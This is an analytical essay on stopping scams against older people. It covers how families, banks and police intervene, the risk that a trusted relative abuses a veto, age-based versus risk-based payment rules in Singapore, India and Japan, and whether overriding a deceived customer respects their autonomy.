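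### What happens inside families

Most attempts to stop an older person from paying a scammer happen at home, without any special legal power. In *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied 13,082 posts about scams against older people on Reddit, the American discussion site, and 3,933 on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese one. They used AI models to find and classify the posts, then checked samples by hand.

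Relatives had spotted the scam in 74% of the Reddit posts, the older person in 14% and a bank or other institution in 2%. These figures exaggerate the family's role, because worried relatives write many of the posts and people have no reason to post about a scam that a bank quietly stops. But they show how often a family knows about a fraud and can't end it. Of the 3,979 posts that recorded how the older person reacted, 68% described resistance or continued involvement. Some people denied the fraud, defended the scammer or stayed in contact, and some became angry with their relatives.

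The reaction depended heavily on the type of scam.

| Type of scam on Reddit | Older person resisted or stayed involved |
|---|---|
| Romance | 91% |
| Investment | 86% |
| Impersonation of an organisation or authority | 32% |
| Phishing or account takeover | 28% |

Unlike a fake tax inspector, who has only frightened the victim, a fake fiancé has been good company for months. One woman told her family that even if the man was a scammer, he was "someone that talks kindly to her". A safeguard made the scam more believable to a grandfather who ignored a police warning, because he took his bank's alerts about small withdrawals as a reason to think he was safe.

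Relatives who were right about one scam may still not be believed about the next. A grandchild posting on Baidu Tieba had reported several sellers who used health lectures to find customers, and had recovered more than 100,000 yuan. The grandfather agreed that those sellers were scammers, but said of the newest, "this one definitely is not".

Shame makes it harder to accept a warning. Wang and colleagues cite interviews in which embarrassment kept older Americans from reporting fraud, and admitting a mistake to a son who has been shouting about it for weeks is presumably harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that a doctor, an old friend or someone of the same age might succeed where relatives fail. In one Baidu Tieba post, a family spent a whole day persuading a grandmother to return an oxygen machine, and then a phone call from the great-aunt who had introduced the seller changed her mind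 back. Nobody has tested whether outsiders do better, but the call suggests that who gives the advice matters a great deal.

Distance matters because relatives often discover scams by accident. One found a bottle of "cell regeneration water" while visiting grandparents, and another noticed strange charges on their phone bills. A daughter living abroad would see neither. If her parents agreed, a bank could alert her to unusual payments without letting her block them.

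What relatives do next depends on whether the older person cooperates. The table gives the share of Reddit posts that mentioned each action.

| Action by relatives | Older person accepted the warning | Older person resisted or stayed involved |
|---|---|---|
| Locked accounts or changed passwords | 33% | 9% |
| Monitored phone or internet use | 7% | 17% |
| Took over the person's finances | 4% | 7% |

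Changing a password usually requires the account holder's help, but looking through their phone does not. Relatives may therefore turn to surveillance when they can't get consent, though surveillance may also make some people resist. The posts can't show which came first. The gap in the first row is also probably too large. When people relabelled 1,000 posts by hand, they found account locks in 22% of posts where the older person accepted the warning and 8% where the person resisted it.

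A relative who takes over a scam victim's accounts may not keep control of them. One relative found that the scammer was coaching the victim on how to take the accounts back.

Families who asked for help had mixed results. Among Reddit posts that recorded an outcome, 63% of those mentioning the police or another government agency described a refusal to help, and 25% described an effective intervention. Of those mentioning banks, 42% described a refusal, 40% an effective intervention, and 18% an intervention that came too late. Each label applies to the whole post, which may mention several institutions, so these percentages don't measure how often the police or banks themselves refused or helped.

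Wang and colleagues propose that banks should let relatives report a suspected scam even when the customer refuses to complain. The bank would investigate and perhaps hold the payment, but the relative would gain no control over the account. This fits the evidence better than giving relatives a veto, because they are often good at noticing a fraud but bad at persuading the victim.

### When the trusted person is the thief

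Some relatives are the criminals. Wang and colleagues found 1,530 Reddit posts about exploitation by a carer or relative. Tactics to isolate the victim appeared in 21% of them, a higher share than in any other category. Where the outcome could be coded, only about 4% of these posts described someone stopping the exploitation before money was lost, compared with 66% for scams in which a stranger impersonates a family member.

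A trusted person with a veto could use it to isolate the victim further. Suppose a nephew lives with his aunt and has pressed her to name him as her trusted person. He can approve her transfers to himself, refuse one to her other nephew, and learn from a notification that she has paid a lawyer. Business Today's *Can a trusted family member stop you from losing your life savings* (2026) raises the question of privacy, which matters in honest families too. A widow may not want her children to know how much she gives to a church or a new partner.

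Banks could reduce these risks by asking customers in private whom they want to name as a trusted person, letting them name two people, and not letting trusted persons approve payments to themselves. The Reserve Bank asked in April whether banks should verify trusted persons independently or rely on what the customer declares. An identity check would not show why the customer chose that person.

Singapore's orders may not reach this kind of abuse. The opposition politician Jamus Lim points out that the Act defines scams through specific penal code offences, mainly cheating (Lim, in *Can the government protect people from themselves*). That definition might not cover a son who bullies his mother into handing over her pension without deceiving her.

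### What older people ask for

In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, residents of an American independent living facility wanted a different kind of family help. One followed a grandson's advice to let callers leave a message if the matter was important. Many had already agreed on a code word with relatives. When a caller recently claimed to be one resident's grandson, she asked which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up.

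In each of these practices, relatives give advice or information but have no power over the older person's money, and the older person decides what to do. The residents might still accept a trusted person with a veto, since the discussions were about recognising a fake caller, not stopping a payment.

Family advice can also backfire. In the study, some residents who ignored unknown callers had missed urgent medical messages. The residents all came from a single facility, and we can learn little from the study about people who have no family to call. A rule that requires a trusted person would be hardest on them. A bank could offer a trained staff member instead, although someone would have to pay for that.

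In participatory design, the people who will use a safeguard help design it. In *Hear Us, then Protect Us* (2025), Zhai, Xue and colleagues used this method with older adults to explore safeguards against deepfake scams. Banks could do the same before settling the details of a trusted-person scheme, by asking customers in their seventies and eighties which payments they would want to keep private, how long a genuine payment could reasonably wait, and whom the bank should ring if they were afraid of their own son.

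### By age, by payment or everyone?

A rule that restricts payments can apply to people above a certain age, to payments that look risky, or to everybody. The next table compares these options using the earlier invented example of a million payments, 1,000 of them scams, with the same risk detector. It assumes that older customers make 20% of the payments and suffer 15% of the scams.

| Rule | Scams covered | Scams missed | Honest payments interrupted | Interruptions per scam covered |
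|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older customers only | 150 | 850 | 199,850 | 1,332 |
| Risky payments only | 500 | 500 | 9,990 | 20 |
| Every payment | 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 | 999 |

In this example, the age rule interrupts more honest payments for each scam it covers than a rule that applies to everyone. This happens whenever older people's share of the scams is smaller than their share of the payments.

The 15% in the invented example is close to the real share in Singapore, where elderly people made up 14.4% of scam victims in the first half of 2026 and 64.4% of victims were under 50, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. But elderly victims lost S$42,347 each on average, the most of any age group. If each case had one victim, they lost about S$103 million, or a quarter of the total. An age rule therefore looks better when we count money instead of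 people. In the example, it would interrupt about 8,000 honest payments for each 1% of stolen money it covered, compared with about 10,000 under a rule for everyone. This advantage is small, and the age rule would still not cover three quarters of the losses.

India had even less evidence for its threshold of 70. Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) notes that comprehensive figures on fraud by age are not public. The Reserve Bank asked whether the age limit was reasonable and whether the rule should cover every disabled person. The proposed rule would have required a 30-year-old deaf programmer to have someone else approve a large transfer, but would have let a 60-year-old who had never understood the banking app send their savings to a stranger without approval.

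The age rule also carries the most stigma, because the bank signals to competent customers on every large transfer that it doubts their judgement. The right to opt out helps only if customers can use it easily. Moneylife warns that branch visits or extensive paperwork could make opting out less of a real choice, and these would be hardest on people with poor mobility or low technical literacy. But if opting out takes one tap, a scammer can talk the customer through it.

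Some Japanese banks limit cash-machine transfers for customers above a certain age, often 70, who have not made one for a year or more. Most people who never use a service lose little when a bank restricts it, so this rule should interrupt far fewer honest payments than one based on age alone. But if not using the service is the sign of risk, a bank could drop the age threshold and apply the same limit to a 40-year-old who has never made such a transfer.

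A rule based on the payment avoids most of the stigma, since the bank can call the transfer unusual without saying anything about the customer. But the detector in the example misses half of all scams, including any that look like ordinary payments. The rule can also discriminate indirectly. If a bank's software raises older customers' risk scores because they lose more money, they will face more interruptions even though nobody wrote an age rule. Banks should therefore compare false alarms across age groups.

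A safeguard that applies to everyone singles no one out, but its burden must be small because almost everyone who bears it is honest. For example, India's November draft would have banks keep digital payment channels off for new customers until they explicitly agree to activate them, according to *RBI Wants Customers To Control Digital Payments* (Panda, 2026). Someone who pays only in cash or at a branch could leave the channels off, and a scammer would then have to coach them through one more step. Customers who want to pay by phone would switch the channels on once. This default would not protect people who already have these channels, or someone who activates them and receives a scam call a year later.

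Blocking a payment is a strong power, and the evidence favours basing it on the payment's risk rather than the customer's age. A bank can still use age to decide which customers to offer help, such as an appointment to set up payment limits, as long as they are free to decline.

### Is a deceived choice the customer's own?

The case against all these powers is that adults may do as they like with their own money. They may gamble it, give it to a preacher or lend it to a nephew who is unlikely to repay it. An 80-year-old has the same right as a 40-year-old. A bank or relative who takes that right away diminishes the person's standing as an adult, even if the money is safer.

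Supporters of intervention reply that a deceived choice is not really the customer's own. Sharon Brightwell meant to pay her daughter's bail, not to give $15,000 to a stranger, so stopping her would have helped her do what she wanted. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, pulling him back does not infringe his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river.

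The reply is convincing for a distress call, but Mill's example applies only when the bridge is certainly unsafe and there is no time to warn the man about to cross it. When there is only a risk, Mill thought people should warn him and then let him decide.

The first condition rules out using this reply to defend an age threshold. In the invented example, the age rule interrupts 199,850 payments by people whom nobody has deceived, so the bank is overriding choices that were fully their own. A detector has the same problem on a smaller scale, since about 95% of the payments it flags are legitimate. A flag can justify a pause and a conversation, but hardly a refusal the customer can't challenge.

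The second condition is a problem for Singapore's orders, because the police may issue one only after trying to convince the person. Mill's man has now been warned about the bridge and still wants to cross. Supporters can answer that he still believes the bridge is sound, because a skilled scammer has given him reasons to distrust the warning. That answer is fair when the person's decision depends entirely on a false belief, such as the belief that an investment account holds real money. If the police could prove to the person that the account was empty, the person would presumably stop paying.

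The case for overruling a customer is less clear in some romance scams. The woman who said the man talked kindly to her, even if he was a scammer, also told her relative to let her find out on her own. Her family may be right that she is mistaken about him, but she seems to be paying partly for attention she really does receive. A lonely person who fully understood this and still chose to send $50 a month would be making a sad choice, but she wouldn't be deceived. It is hard for a police officer to tell the difference, because a completely deceived victim might say the same thing.

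The reply also can't justify restrictions that go beyond the deception. If a false fiancé deceives someone, that could justify the police blocking transfers to him, but not controlling the victim's grocery money, because the victim has not been deceived about groceries. The gentler limits that Singapore decided not to prioritise would therefore be easier to defend as well as more convenient.

The economist Walter Theseira gives a different reason for intervening. In Al Jazeera's *As Scams Soar Singapore Decides To Protect Victims From Themselves*, he says the right to spend may have to give way if a person's decisions leave them dependent on society or encourage more crime. This reason doesn't depend on whether the victim was deceived, so it avoids the puzzle about the lonely customer. But the concern about dependence would also apply to someone who gambles away a pension, and few people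 would let the police freeze that person's accounts. The concern about crime applies more specifically to scams, because each payment helps to fund more of them. It is a reason to stop large payments to known criminals, whatever the sender's age.

Customers can avoid much of this conflict by choosing their own restrictions before any scammer calls. Singapore's banks offer Money Lock, which lets customers set aside money that nobody can transfer digitally, as Sun told parliament. A later block then enforces the customer's own decision. People can change their minds for good reasons, so they must have a way to undo the choice, preferably a slow one that involves talking to bank staff. To reach people who would never find such a tool, a bank could ask every customer, at the counter or by post as well as in the app, for the most they would ever want to send to a stranger in one day.

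If a customer has set no limit and is already in love with a suspected scammer, a bank or the police could hold payments to that person without restricting ordinary spending. After a few weeks, an independent tribunal could decide whether the evidence was strong enough to continue the hold.
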